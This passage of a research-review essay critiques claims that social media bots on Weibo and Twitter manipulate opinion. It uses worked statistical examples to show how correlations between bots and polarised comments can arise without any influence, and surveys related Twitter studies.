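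"Might" is a fair word for a correlation, but Wan and colleagues make firmer claims elsewhere. In their ethics statement, they write that the research "demonstrates" that bots amplify misinformation and manipulate public opinion. The caption to a chart of the bots' comments describes them as "manipulating public opinions". In the abstract, they write that bots post similar content "aiming to manipulate" opinion, which is a claim about the intentions of the bots' operators, whom the study did not identify.

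Apart from the correlations, the case for manipulation consists of two observations about the bots. The first is that their comments were emotional and took sides. Of 14,191 comments by flagged bots, 76% had a non-neutral sentiment, but the most common emotion was happiness (4,604 comments), ahead of anger (3,689). The largest group by stance was neutral (6,744 comments), while 4,757 comments opposed the post and 2,690 supported it. Wan and colleagues do not compare these figures with those for human commenters, and they write elsewhere that public reactions are always emotional. So the bots may have been no more emotional than the human commenters.

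Wan and colleagues also observe that bots publish similar content, which they connect with the bandwagon effect, the tendency to do something because others are doing it. They measured how much the posts on one account's timeline resemble each other. The average was 0.260 for bots and 0.247 for people in one half of the data, and 0.326 and 0.301 in the other, so bots repeated themselves slightly more than people did. A bandwagon would need many accounts repeating the same thing, which this score does not measure. Annotators were also supposed to use repetition as one sign of a bot, so some difference was almost guaranteed.

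In the abstract of the first preprint, from August 2024, Wan and colleagues wrote that bots "reverse public stances", although that version contained no correlations between bots and comments. The version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, includes the correlations and has a milder abstract. Neither version follows the same person's stance before and after an encounter with a bot, which would be necessary to show that bots reverse stances.

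Some of the published figures may also be out of date. The researchers retrained their bot detector between the two versions, and the number of flagged bots fell from 68,040 to 65,749. Yet the breakdown of the bots' comments by stance and sentiment is identical in both versions, to the last digit. The retrained detector would almost certainly have changed the breakdown, so the chart probably still uses the old labels.

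### Opposing a false post

Only about 1% of commenters openly supported the post, and the rest were neutral or opposed. A "polarised" thread in this study is therefore mostly one in which many people oppose the post, which may be a good thing if the post is false.

One false post in MISBOT shows a video of a sinking ship, with the claim that it is a cruise ship that capsized off Thailand in July 2018. The first comment, 21 minutes later, was "This video is not about the accident in Thailand." Two more people called the post wrong or fake within the next half hour. The next day someone asked where the video was from, and another user answered that it was said to be an old one from India. The thread is highly polarised by the study's measure because at least three of the five comments oppose the post, even though the commenters agreed with each other and were right.

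Wan and colleagues considered this explanation in the 2024 preprint, speculating that people who discuss misinformation tend to debunk it. The published version omits the remark but does not contradict it. To find out how much of the opposition was correction, someone would have to read a sample of the opposing comments and separate those that dispute the facts from those that attack a person, a group or a policy.

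The stance classifier is poorly suited to making such distinctions. It was trained on C-STANCE, a Weibo dataset that *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) classes as sentence-level, meaning it contains separate texts rather than discussions. That training is little help with replies like the one about India. *C-MTCSD* (2025) introduced a dataset of 24,264 labelled examples from Weibo conversations. Even the paper's best approach, which used a large language model, reached an F1 score of only 64.07% in the hardest test, on subjects missing from its training data. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100%.

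If 2,690 of the bots' comments were supportive, that is 19% of what they wrote, against about 1% among commenters in general. For those 2,690 to be 1% of all comments, the dataset would need about 269,000 comments, with every supportive one written by a bot. Wan and colleagues give no total. Either bots wrote much of the open support in the dataset, or the two percentages come from different ways of counting. If bots did defend posts that hardly anyone else defended, that would be a more striking difference from human commenters than anything in the correlations. It would also be odd for such support to produce threads full of opposition.

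### More opposition, fewer bots

False posts consistently drew more opposition and fewer neutral comments than true posts. Bots made up a smaller share of commenters on false posts (10.9%) than on true posts (14.7%), the opposite of what we would expect if they were the main reason for this difference. Bots were also a smaller share of all active accounts that reposted, liked or commented on false posts, at 13.65% compared with 16.67% for true posts.

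Something other than the share of bots must therefore explain why false posts met more opposition, and the obvious candidate is that they were false. Bots could still have had an effect within each group. For example, the false posts with the most bots may have drawn more opposition than other false posts. Pooling the two groups could hide part of such a link, since the group with more opposition has fewer bots. Separate correlations for true and false posts would show whether the link exists, but Wan and colleagues published only the pooled ones.

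Bots made up 20.19% of the active accounts that published the false posts (767 of 3,799), compared with 16% of all active accounts in the dataset. This fits the idea that bots help put false stories into circulation better than the idea that they shape the tone of the comments.

### The falling share of neutral comments

Wan and colleagues also looked at how stances changed as comments accumulated. The neutral share fell by "around 11%" between the early comments and the complete threads. They do not specify whether this means 11 percentage points or 11% of the starting share. They conclude that the public becomes more polarised as information spreads, especially when the information is false.

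This pattern over time would look the same whether or not bots had caused it. People who arrive late may have heard elsewhere that a story is false, or may comment only if they feel strongly. The pattern does not hold for every post either: in the shipwreck thread, the corrections came first and the question came a day later.

It would be more useful to compare threads with many bots to threads with few or none. If the share of neutral comments fell equally in both, bots would be an unlikely cause. A steeper fall in threads with many bots would be consistent with bot influence, though angry threads might also attract bots. Wan and colleagues had the time of each comment and a label for each active account, so they could have made this comparison, but the published version does not include it.

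### Stated limits and later work

Wan and colleagues name three limits. The dataset has no information on who follows whom, so it may miss connections between bots and genuine accounts. The detector may overlook some bots. All the data come from Weibo, so the results may not apply to X or Reddit. They also warn that their labels may reflect the annotators' biases, and that moderators should use them only for an initial screening. They do not list the problem of inferring influence from a correlation as a limit.

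Wan and colleagues link to the code and dataset on their project page, so other researchers could fill several of these gaps without collecting new data. They could repeat the correlations for true and false posts separately, count only the bots that commented, and leave the bots' own comments out of the totals. Nobody seems to have published such a re-analysis yet.

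## How the same correlation can arise when bots influence nobody

Bots and non-neutral comments can correlate as strongly as they did on Weibo even if nobody reads a bot's comment. This can happen in at least six ways, and several may apply to the same data.

### Long threads contain more of everything

Suppose that bots write about 10% of the comments in every thread on a platform, and that about 30% of the comments are non-neutral. The exact numbers vary by chance, so a thread of 100 comments might have 8 bot comments or 13. Suppose that both counts follow a Poisson distribution, which means that the variance of each (the square of its standard deviation) equals its mean. Suppose also that the two counts are independent, so that among threads of the same length, those with more bot comments do not tend to have more non-neutral comments.

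The coefficient r is the covariance of two quantities divided by the square root of the product of their variances. The covariance is positive if both quantities tend to be above average in the same threads. If threads have a mean length μ with a standard deviation σ, and bot comments B and non-neutral comments C make up the proportions a and b of each thread on average, then

Cov(B, C) = abσ²

Var(B) = aμ + a²σ²

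Var(C) = bμ + b²σ²

The covariance comes entirely from thread length, because longer threads have more bot activity and more polarised comments. In each variance, the first term is the scatter due to chance and the second is the scatter due to thread length.

Now let the mean length be 100 comments and the standard deviation 36, so that most threads have between 64 and 136 comments. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,296 = 38.9, and the variances are 10 + 13.0 = 23.0 and 30 + 116.6 = 146.6. Therefore

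r = 38.9 / √(23.0 × 146.6) = 0.67

This is close to the correlation Wan and colleagues found for counts on Weibo, even though no bot in the example influenced anyone. The result depends on how much the threads differ in length.

| Standard deviation of thread length (mean 100) | r between the two counts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.39 |
| 36 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms. On every platform, most threads were short and a few were enormous. When thread lengths are distributed this way, their standard deviation is often larger than their mean, in which case the example would predict an r above 0.9.

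The Weibo figure may be lower because the proportions of bots and non-neutral comments also vary from thread to thread. Suppose the bots' share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the non-neutral share has one of 15 points, and the two are unrelated. If the standard deviation of thread length is 100, r falls from 0.94 to 0.64.

Comparing shares instead of counts removes this effect in the example, where the two shares don't correlate. On Weibo, the correlations between shares were 0.20 and 0.25, so something else must be contributing to the link.

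Thread length may still play a part. Avalle and colleagues found that longer threads had a larger share of toxic comments in almost all their datasets, counting a comment as toxic if a classifier rated it as rude enough to make people leave the discussion. If bot operators prefer long threads because more people read them, the share of toxic comments and the share of bot comments will both rise with length and correlate with each other.

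### Counting the bots' own comments

If a researcher counts all the non-neutral comments in a thread, the total includes those that bots wrote. Suppose that people write non-neutral comments 40% of the time and bots 70% of the time, whatever anyone else writes. Then

non-neutral share = 40% × (1 − bots' share) + 70% × bots' share

A thread without bots has 40% non-neutral comments, and a thread in which bots write 30% of the comments has 49%. The second thread looks more polarised, although every person in it behaves as they would have without the bots.

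This overlap alone can produce a correlation as large as those between shares on Weibo. For example, if bots write 15% of comments on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the non-neutral share of people's comments has a standard deviation of 15 points, r would be about 0.23 in long threads, where chance matters little. Wan and colleagues do not describe removing the bots' comments before calculating their correlations.

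The overlap weakens the correlation if bots are calmer than people, but it can be hard to tell whether they are. Loru, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity*, studied 11 million tweets from the month before the 2019 British election. They compared users by the most toxic tenth of their tweets and retweets, scored from 0 to 1. Coordinated accounts averaged 0.43 and other users 0.47. When retweets were excluded, the coordinated accounts were slightly more toxic, at 0.52 against 0.49.

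Reactions to posts by coordinated accounts can also come from the accounts themselves. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) identified 734,173 accounts on X that posted mostly in Chinese and mostly copied text. When a post by one of these accounts drew at least a thousand reactions, most of them came from other accounts in the group. A researcher who took those reactions as the public's response would mostly be counting the coordinated accounts again.

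### Shares with the same denominator

Dividing by thread length solves one problem but can create another. In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson warned that two ratios with the same denominator tend to correlate even if the underlying quantities are unrelated. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, Udny Yule's textbook, illustrates this with three bones. If someone measures these bones in many skeletons and groups the measurements in threes at random, the lengths within a group are unrelated. But a long third bone lowers both the ratio of the first bone to the third and the ratio of the second to the third, so the two ratios correlate.

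If v is the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean, the correlation is approximately

r = v₃² / √[(v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)]

If all three quantities have the same v, r is 0.5.

In a comment stream, the total number of comments takes the place of the third bone. Suppose a thread about a street closure has 100 comments, 10 of them from bots and 30 non-neutral. Then someone shares the post in a cycling group, whose members add 100 neutral questions. These questions lower the bots' share from 10% to 5% and the non-neutral share from 30% to 15%.

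The effect is large if the numbers of bots and angry comments don't depend on thread length. Suppose about 5 bots and 20 angry regulars turn up under every post. With the earlier thread lengths (a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 36), the formula gives an r of about 0.5 between the shares. But if both counts grow in proportion to length, the shares are a better measure than the counts, which would be misleading. According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, the choice between shares and counts depends on whether the causes act directly on the ratios or on the absolute quantities.

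The data of Avalle and colleagues don't fit the idea of angry regulars well for hostile comments. A fixed number of regulars would make up a smaller share of longer threads, but the toxic share usually rose with length. If operators sent the same number of bots to every post, the bots' share would fall with length while the toxic share rose, making the correlation negative. Shared denominators are therefore probably not the main reason for the positive link on Weibo.

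### Controversial subjects

Controversy is the obvious candidate for a common cause, a third factor that raises both bot activity and polarised comments. A post about immigration may attract both political bots and angry people, while a post about a recipe attracts few of either. According to *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025), controversial posts are often political and tend to draw more toxic replies, although some highly controversial political posts don't.

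For example, suppose bots write on average 5% of the comments under recipes and 15% under posts about immigration, and that on average 20% of the comments under recipes and 50% under immigration posts are non-neutral. Within each subject, the two shares are unrelated and vary from post to post, with standard deviations of 5 points for bots and 15 points for non-neutral comments. If a researcher pools equal numbers of posts on both subjects, the correlation between the two shares is 0.5. If both standard deviations are twice as large, it is 0.2.

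Pearson also noticed that a mixture of different groups will show some correlation even if there is none within any group. The lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* reproduces the passage where he wrote this. Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* adds the condition that the groups must differ in their averages on both quantities. If bots were equally common under recipes and immigration posts, pooling the two would not create a link between bots and polarised comments.

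In the Weibo data, false posts drew more opposition but had a smaller share of bots, so mixing them with other posts would tend to weaken the correlation. But the false posts alone include stories about a typhoon, a ban on coal imports and a woman beaten in a barbecue restaurant. These subjects probably differ in how many bots and how much anger they attract.

Outside events can also affect bots and people at the same time. Ichikawa and colleagues found that posts by coordinated accounts and by ordinary Chinese-language accounts rose suddenly on 13 November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Only 3 of the coordinated accounts' 207,534 posts with text contained words for the attack, compared with 1,363 of 431,980 posts by ordinary accounts, which gives little support to the suspicion that the coordinated accounts were trying to bury the news.

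A change in X's payment rules fits the timing and the content better. From 8 November, X paid its users according to how many paying subscribers engaged with their posts. This gave both coordinated and ordinary accounts a new reason to post. Words about the payments were seven times as common among the coordinated accounts. Ichikawa and colleagues call this explanation tentative, partly because a change in how X sorts posts by language could have produced the same jump.

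Six months later, the coordinated accounts went from 85,000 posts on 24 May 2025 to 953,000 the next day, while ordinary Chinese-language accounts posted about as much as before. So a huge increase in coordinated posts doesn't necessarily make other people post more. But much of this material was scraps of text about a chance to make money, which makes it a poor test of political persuasion.

The survey *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) describes a similar pattern for political and toxic content. Coordinated accounts become much more active around important events, while toxicity and polarisation among other users stay comparatively stable. Loru and colleagues saw this in the British election, when coordinated accounts became more toxic around events such as television debates but the average hourly toxicity of other users barely changed. Where this pattern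 holds, it is evidence against coordinated accounts strongly influencing everyone else's tone, but it also means that events do not always make both groups angrier.

### Bots that come to the argument

Operators may also send bots to threads that are already heated. An operator who wants an audience for a slogan has good reason to choose a post where people are arguing, and software can find such posts automatically.

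Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, built bots that replied to personal insults on Reddit to try to reduce them. Their program scanned new comments for insults and randomly assigned the people who wrote them to a treatment or a control group. When someone in the treatment group posted an insult in a suitable forum, a bot replied with one of 35 messages meant to calm things down. The replies could reduce the rate of insults. Messages that expressed appreciation worked best, but some other strategies did not work.

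Suppose someone who doesn't know about the experiment counts bots and insults. They find that 200 of 1,000 threads contain an insult, and that bots reply in 100 of those threads and no others. All 100 threads with a bot contain an insult, compared with 100 of the 900 without one, so the correlation between having a bot and having an insult is 0.67. If they took this correlation as a sign of influence, they would conclude that the bots make people more insulting, when in fact the bots make people less so.

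The order of comments can help to show whether bots cause polarised comments or respond to them. In the imaginary Reddit threads, every insult comes before the bot's reply, so the bot can't have caused it. A single total for each finished thread, like the totals behind the Weibo correlations, leaves out this order.

### Ranking systems

Platforms decide which posts people see, and bots often find posts in the same feeds and trending lists. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, point out that recommendation algorithms tend to favour posts with more early activity. Posts that receive many early comments may also have been more engaging to begin with. Early comments and later engagement can therefore be correlated even if the comments influence nobody.

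Suppose that 5% of the accounts that see a post are bots, and that every account, human or not, comments on one in 50 posts it sees. If the platform shows a dull post to 1,000 accounts, it gets about 19 comments from people and 1 from a bot. If an angry argument gets another post into the feeds of 20,000 accounts, it gets about 380 comments from people and 20 from bots. The angrier post gets 20 times as many bot comments because the platform showed it to 20 times as many accounts.

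The bots' share is 5% in both threads, so ranking creates a correlation between shares only if bots depend on ranking more than people do. This would happen if, for example, bot operators took their targets straight from a list of trending posts while people also found posts through friends. Ranking also affects which posts enter a dataset, as with the trending posts in the Weibo study.

Early comments from bots can also raise a post's ranking and put it in more feeds. This changes what people see, but the extra readers may still write what they would have written under any post on that subject. The bots would then cause more angry comments under this post without changing anyone's opinion.

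### When influence leaves no correlation

It would be just as wrong to conclude from a weak correlation that bots have no influence. Random labelling errors weaken correlations, and Yule's textbook has a simple formula for a related case. If a researcher adds n₂ unrelated pairs of measurements to n₁ pairs with a correlation of r, without changing the averages or the spread, the new correlation is

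r × n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

For example, if the correlation is 0.4 in 10,000 threads and the bot labels in another 10,000 are random, the correlation across all 20,000 is 0.2.

A correlation also requires the bots' share of comments to vary between threads. If bots wrote exactly 10% of the comments in every thread, they could make people much angrier everywhere without producing a correlation, because there would be no threads with fewer bots to compare. If the share varies only a little, the correlation can be weak even when the effect is strong. Suppose that each additional percentage point of bots raises the share of angry comments by one point, which would be a strong effect, and that other causes make the angry share vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the bots' share has a standard deviation of 10 points, r is 0.55. If it has a standard deviation of 2 points, r is only 0.13, although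 the effect is the same.

Some changes of opinion don't affect the share of non-neutral comments. If bots persuade ten supporters of a street closure to oppose it, and all ten say so in the comments, the share stays the same. If bots frighten ten opponents into silence, the share falls, and the bots appear to have made the discussion calmer.

The people bots influence may never comment. In Donati and Song's survey of American adults, 86% said they read comments on social media at least sometimes, and more than half said they did so often. A bot could change the minds of many silent readers without affecting the tone of the comments.

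### What a careful study of comment streams would do

A better study could use the same kind of public data as the Weibo study but compare them differently. It would first leave out the bots' comments and measure only what people wrote. This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because detectors miss some bots. Wan and colleagues reported a recall of 52.8% for their stricter cut-off. If a detector caught that share of the bots in the thread where bots write 30% of the comments and the non-neutral share is 49% instead of 40%, the remaining comments would still be 45% non-neutral.

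The researchers would then compare threads of similar length. The effect of such adjustments can be large, as in the regressions in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), which relate contact between bots and people to how densely the people in online communities connect with each other. The coefficient for contact with bots was about −0.63 before adjusting for the number of people and how much they posted, and −0.42 afterwards. In the model with the most terms it was −0.22, with a standard error of 0.25, so no longer distinguishable from zero.

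Controlling for thread length is tricky because bots may affect it. If bots attract more people to a thread, comparing only threads of the same final length hides part of their effect. Comparing threads that had the same number of human comments when the first bot arrived would be safer.

Researchers should also compare posts on the same topic, and preferably on the same story. The Weibo data suit this because many accounts posted nearly the same false story. Posts on the same story had an average similarity of 0.94, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A researcher could therefore check whether people commented differently on the copies with more bots. The copies would still differ in who posted them, when, and how many followers the poster had.

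*Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026) compares what people wrote before and after the first bot comment in 1,511 discussion threads among software developers. The average probability that a human comment was neutral fell from 55.5% to 54.3% after the bot commented, so the threads became more polarised by the Weibo study's measure. But the largest increase was in gratitude, which rose by 42%, while confusion fell by 19%. The bots may have helped, or people may thank each other more towards the end of a discussion, once someone has solved the problem.

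To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to check whether the mood changed at the same point in similar threads without bots. How threads normally develop depends on the platform and on what researchers measure. The neutral share fell over time on Weibo, whereas Avalle and colleagues found that toxicity stayed mostly level during long threads.

Loru and colleagues come closest to this design. They studied only what ordinary users wrote on one subject after interacting with other people's tweets. Users' tweets had an average toxicity of 0.192 after they interacted only with coordinated accounts, and 0.212 after they interacted only with other accounts. When the tweets they interacted with were toxic, the averages were higher but nearly the same for both groups (0.235 and 0.229). What the tweets contained apparently mattered more than whether a coordinated account had sent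 them.

That result has limits. The 5,438 coordinated accounts were very active retweeters who shared similar tweets, and many may have been sincere party supporters. "Interacting" meant retweeting, quoting or replying, so the comparison leaves out people who only read the tweets. Users who chose to interact with coordinated accounts may also have been calmer to begin with. Granger tests and matched comparisons deal with some of these problems. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) applies both to online activism.

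Finally, the researchers would publish the list of accounts they labelled as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that everyone should ignore claims about the influence of social bots that come without such a list. This is a harsh rule, but a list lets others check whether any of the accounts belong to real people, such as paediatricians. Publishing it can also expose real people to false accusations, so sharing it with other researchers on request may be a better compromise.

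Even after all this, the researchers would not know who had seen the bots' comments, what silent readers thought, whether commenters believed what they wrote, or why the operators had chosen those threads. An operator who expects a row over a television debate can send bots before the first angry comment arrives. Researchers who compared comments from before and after the bots arrived would then blame the bots for anger that the debate had caused.

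## What studies on Twitter found about bots, stance and sentiment

Most studies of bots and opinion used Twitter, because until 2023 the company let researchers download millions of tweets cheaply. They usually compare accounts or tweets from a single period instead of following the same people over time, so they share the main weakness of the Weibo correlations. But some also compare bots with the politicians, celebrities and news outlets that many people follow, which the Weibo study did not do.

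### Bots and the tone of a debate

Violence broke out on 1 October 2017, when Catalonia held a referendum on independence from Spain. For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico collected about 3.6 million tweets from the days around the vote. By their count, bots produced 23.6% of the posts and 38.8% of the replies.

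To compare tone, the researchers sorted retweets and mentions into four groups, according to whether the sender and recipient were people or bots. A program scored the sentiment of each message, and they tracked each group's average over the period. Messages to people were positive on average until 30 September and turned negative on 1 October, whether they came from people or bots. Messages to bots stayed close to neutral throughout, regardless of the sender.

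Much of the match between the sentiment of bots and people follows from how retweets work, so it does not by itself show that they made each other angrier. Retweets made up 74% of what bots sent to people, and a retweet repeats the original author's words. When people became angrier, the bots that retweeted them automatically scored as angrier too. When people retweeted bots, they likewise repeated the bots' words, which were neutral on average. This is some evidence against people passing on inflammatory material written by bots, although strongly positive and strongly negative tweets could also average out to neutral.

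Stella and colleagues also looked for the two political camps. They kept only the pairs of users with at least one retweet and one reply or mention between them, which left about 12,000 users. They then split these users into two groups with as few links as possible between the groups. Messages were negative on average among supporters of independence and positive among their opponents. In both camps, the bots' messages to people had the same tone as the people's messages to each other.

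The claim that bots added hostility of their own depends mostly on hashtags. In the independence camp, only bots posted the terms that clustered around a hashtag meaning "they are beasts". In the main text, the researchers attribute all the negative associations in that camp to bots, but in a caption they say that people contributed to the other clusters. They had no records of what anyone saw, so the "exposure" in their title means that bots addressed people.

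*Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) analysed more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from August 2018 to June 2022, using a Portuguese dictionary of positive and negative words. The difference between bots and people depended on the minimum bot score used to classify an account as a bot. With a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.7, the bots' average sentiment was flatter than that of people, which swung with political events. With a cut-off of 0.9, the bots' sentiment had sharper spikes than people's.

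Bal and Pacheco suggest that the highest-scoring bots may be more provocative. Another explanation is sample size, since a stricter cut-off leaves fewer accounts, and a daily average of a few tweets varies more than an average of many. The flatter line at the lower cut-offs is harder to explain this way, because bots were presumably the smaller group there too.

The bots' apparent behaviour also changed under the strictest cut-off. Replies rose from about 25% of their tweets to nearly 80% after the presidential election of October 2018, while replies stayed between 20% and 40% of people's tweets. Bal and Pacheco think the bots' operators were trying to join conversations, but the data can't show whether anyone in those conversations reacted.

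*What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) made the broadest comparison, covering about 5 billion tweets by 200 million users around seven events, including elections, the pandemic and the film *Captain Marvel*. In every event, bots used more abusive words and expletives than people did. People used more emotional language overall, except during the 2019 Canadian and 2020 American elections, when bots used more. Ng and Carley interpret this as a deliberate attempt to polarise voters, but word counts can't establish a motive. Their abstract also lists positive words as typical of bots, while their results list them as typical of people.

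*Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (2023) found that bots posted far more than their numbers would suggest and shared lower-quality news than people did, but generally used less toxic language. Taken together, these studies don't show that bots are generally angrier than people.

Fewer studies examine the conversation as a whole. Bulat and Hilbert (2025), in *Quantifying Bot Impact*, collected about 395,000 tweets from a 2019 debate between Democratic presidential candidates. A language program scored each tweet for anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust, and the researchers sorted the scores for each emotion into four levels. With the levels labelled A to D, the anger in successive tweets becomes a string of letters such as ABBDAC. They divided the strings into 650 sequences of 3,000 tweets.

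For each sequence, they calculated two quantities from information theory. Predictive complexity, C, is how much one has to remember about earlier tweets to predict the next as well as possible. Remaining uncertainty, h, is how unpredictable the next tweet is even with that memory. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. For the string ABABAB, C is 1 bit, because one only has to remember which letter came last, and h is 0. For a series of coin tosses, C is 0, because remembering earlier tosses doesn't help, and h is 1 bit.

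In sequences with higher average bot scores, emotions followed more elaborate patterns (a higher C) and were harder to predict (a higher h), even after adjustments for word length, tweet length and timing. This doesn't mean that the tweets were angrier. The highest average bot score for any sequence was only 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evidence is also weaker than 650 independent sequences would provide, because the five emotions were measured in the same tweets. There were only about 130 separate stretches of conversation, each with one average bot score. A dramatic moment in the debate could also have affected both the bot activity and the emotions. Bulat and Hilbert accept this and write that the direction of cause "remains open to interpretation", although elsewhere they describe bots as fundamentally altering online communication.

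### Stance and division

*When negativity is the fuel* (2022) covers 1.2 million tweets from the debate over the Spanish government's handling of the pandemic during the spring 2020 lockdown. The tweets came from 469,616 accounts, and the researchers flagged 15% of these accounts as bots. A classifier estimated how strongly each account was for or against the government. The researchers then compared accounts in pairs, giving a pair a higher score if one account was strongly for the government and the other strongly against it. The resulting index is 1 if two equal camps hold opposite extremes and 0 if everyone agrees.

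Bots scored 0.765 on the index and other accounts 0.761. The researchers call this difference statistically significant, but they tested it on index values from 1,500 random samples of 200 accounts from each group. With enough samples, even a tiny difference becomes significant. The index for all accounts together was 0.76, so Twitter would have been just as divided over the government without the bots.

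Of the bots' messages, 48% were about politics, compared with 21% of messages from other accounts, which wrote mostly about the economy. The bots' political messages were the most polarised, at 0.845, but other accounts' messages about the economy were almost as polarised, at 0.835, and contained more negative words than any other category.

The researchers conclude that bots deepened the debate on some key issues but were not the only source of polarisation. Their figures support the claim that bots were not the only source well. They don't show that bots deepened the debate, because the index measures only how divided each group was, not whether the bots' tweets moved people further apart.

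Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots’ in polarized stance on social media*, tested the link between bots and stance more directly. They started with over 4,000 Twitter users whose tweets annotators had labelled as for or against one of seven topics: atheism, climate change, Hillary Clinton, feminism, abortion, Brexit and immigration. They then listed the accounts each user followed and those each user had retweeted, mentioned or replied to, more than 19 million accounts in total.

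For each topic, Aldayel and Magdy trained two classifiers to predict a user's stance, one mainly from the accounts the user had interacted with and one from the accounts the user followed. Someone who follows a pro-life campaigner, for example, probably opposes abortion, so the campaigner's account would get a large weight. They then checked the 1,000 accounts with the most weight with Botometer, using a cut-off of 0.6. They reasoned that if bots were important to people's stances, many of these accounts would be bots.

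Aldayel and Magdy found that bots made up at most 6% of the accounts most predictive of users' stances among those the users had interacted with, and at most 13% among those they followed. Human accounts with more than 10,000 followers, which are only about 0.05% of Twitter accounts, made up over half on average. Aldayel and Magdy conclude that bots played a minimal role compared with famous people, and that the fear of bots may be exaggerated.

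Aldayel and Magdy still found a connection between bots and stance. For most topics, bots were significantly more common among the accounts people followed than among those they interacted with, so a researcher who counts only retweets and replies could miss part of the bots' role. Aldayel and Magdy acknowledge that they can't tell whether bots shaped people's stances or people followed bots that already agreed with them. They argue that bots have some role either way, because bots would at least reinforce existing views. But a religious person might follow a bot that posts Bible verses without becoming more opposed to atheism.

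The 13% figure is not very solid either. The highest shares came from atheism and climate change, and the classifiers for climate change scored only about 48 out of 100. A program that gives the same answer for every user can score nearly 50 on that measure. The accounts that influence such a weak classifier most may have little to do with stance.

Some of the predictive bots had no obvious connection to the topic. One that helped to predict opposition to atheism posted offers to exchange followers. A bot that supported Hillary Clinton helped to predict opposition to her, perhaps because her opponents were arguing with it.

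Many accounts had disappeared by the time of the analysis, including about 19% of the predictive accounts that users had interacted with. Aldayel and Magdy looked for missing accounts among the 100 most predictive on each side of each topic, and read old tweets that mentioned them to judge which had probably been bots. Even counting these, bots made up less than 11%.

### Ordinary users or famous ones

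Bots can look more or less influential depending on which accounts researchers compare them with. *#DEBATENIGHT* (Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues, 2018) studied 1.45 million users who tweeted around the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in September 2016. It estimated influence from retweets, which is difficult because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet. If Ben retweets Ana and Carla then retweets the same tweet, Carla may have seen it through either of them.

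The researchers' model assumes that people prefer recent tweets and accounts with many followers. The probability that user j retweeted from user i is

p = mᵢ × e^(−r(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / Σₖ mₖ × e^(−r(tⱼ − tₖ))

Here m is an account's number of followers, t is the time of its tweet and r sets how fast interest fades. The sum covers everyone who had already shared the tweet. A tweet's influence is a weighted count of the later retweets that may have come from it, and a user's influence is the average for their tweets.

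By this measure, the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human. A few accounts probably explain much of the gap. The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but the median bot had 190 and the median human had 253. Rizoiu and colleagues write that most bots "are simply ignored". They also warn that detectors often flag accounts run by teams of people as bots, so some of the influential bots may have been organisations.

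The researchers also flagged only 17,561 accounts as bots, or 1.2% of the users. If everyone had tweeted equally often, and all the other users had been as influential as the human group, the bots would have had about 3% of the total influence. Bots tweeted more than people, so their real share was probably higher, but they would have had to tweet about eleven times as often as everyone else to reach a quarter of the total.

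Rizoiu and colleagues also looked at whether bots were more partisan than humans. They used 179 hashtags that clearly favoured one side, and gave each user a score of (R − D) / (R + D), where R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic hashtags in the user's tweets. About 2.5% of bots and 2.4% of humans were clearly partisan. Of the 435 partisan bots, 57.5% were Republican, compared with 55.1% of the partisan humans. The 2.4-point gap is about one standard error for a group of 435, so it could easily be chance.

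González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, found that bots attracted more attention than human accounts, but that verified accounts were significantly more visible than bots. At the time, Twitter gave verification badges mostly to public figures, media outlets and other well-known organisations. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reported that verified media accounts were more central in spreading information than bots, although bots far outnumbered them.

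Both results can be true because ordinary users get so few retweets. In the debate data, 72% of the users who posted an original tweet got none. An account that posts all day and gets a few retweets is far above average, but it still reaches very few people compared with a television channel.

Bots don't always get more engagement than people, though. *Bots’ Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* (2022) covers Spanish-language tweets about vaccines. In the anti-vaccination network, bots wrote 9.4% of the messages but received 4.8% of the interactions, about half as many per message as people did. In *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (2023), bots' tweets got more retweets on average than people's tweets but fewer likes. Ng and Carley found that bots made up about 20% of users but about 7% of the accounts that people interacted with.

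One problem with the comparison with famous accounts is that some of their popularity may come from bots. In the Catalan data, humans and bots addressed the same people most often. Stella and colleagues think the bots targeted influential people, but bots that retweet whatever is popular would produce the same pattern. Such bots could still make famous accounts look more popular than they are.

The weight the classifier gives an account also doesn't measure how many people the account persuaded. Suppose a city is evenly divided over a street closure, and 400 of a bot's 1,000 followers support it while 600 oppose it. If the bot persuades 100 of the opponents, its followers become evenly divided too. Following the bot then no longer helps to predict anyone's stance, so the classifier would give the bot no weight. A famous politician might get a large weight without changing anyone's mind, because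 people tend to follow politicians they already support.

Of the eight main studies, only those by Aldayel and Magdy and by González-Bailón and De Domenico used prominent accounts as the main comparison.

| Study | Platform and occasion | Bot share | Outcome | Association | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
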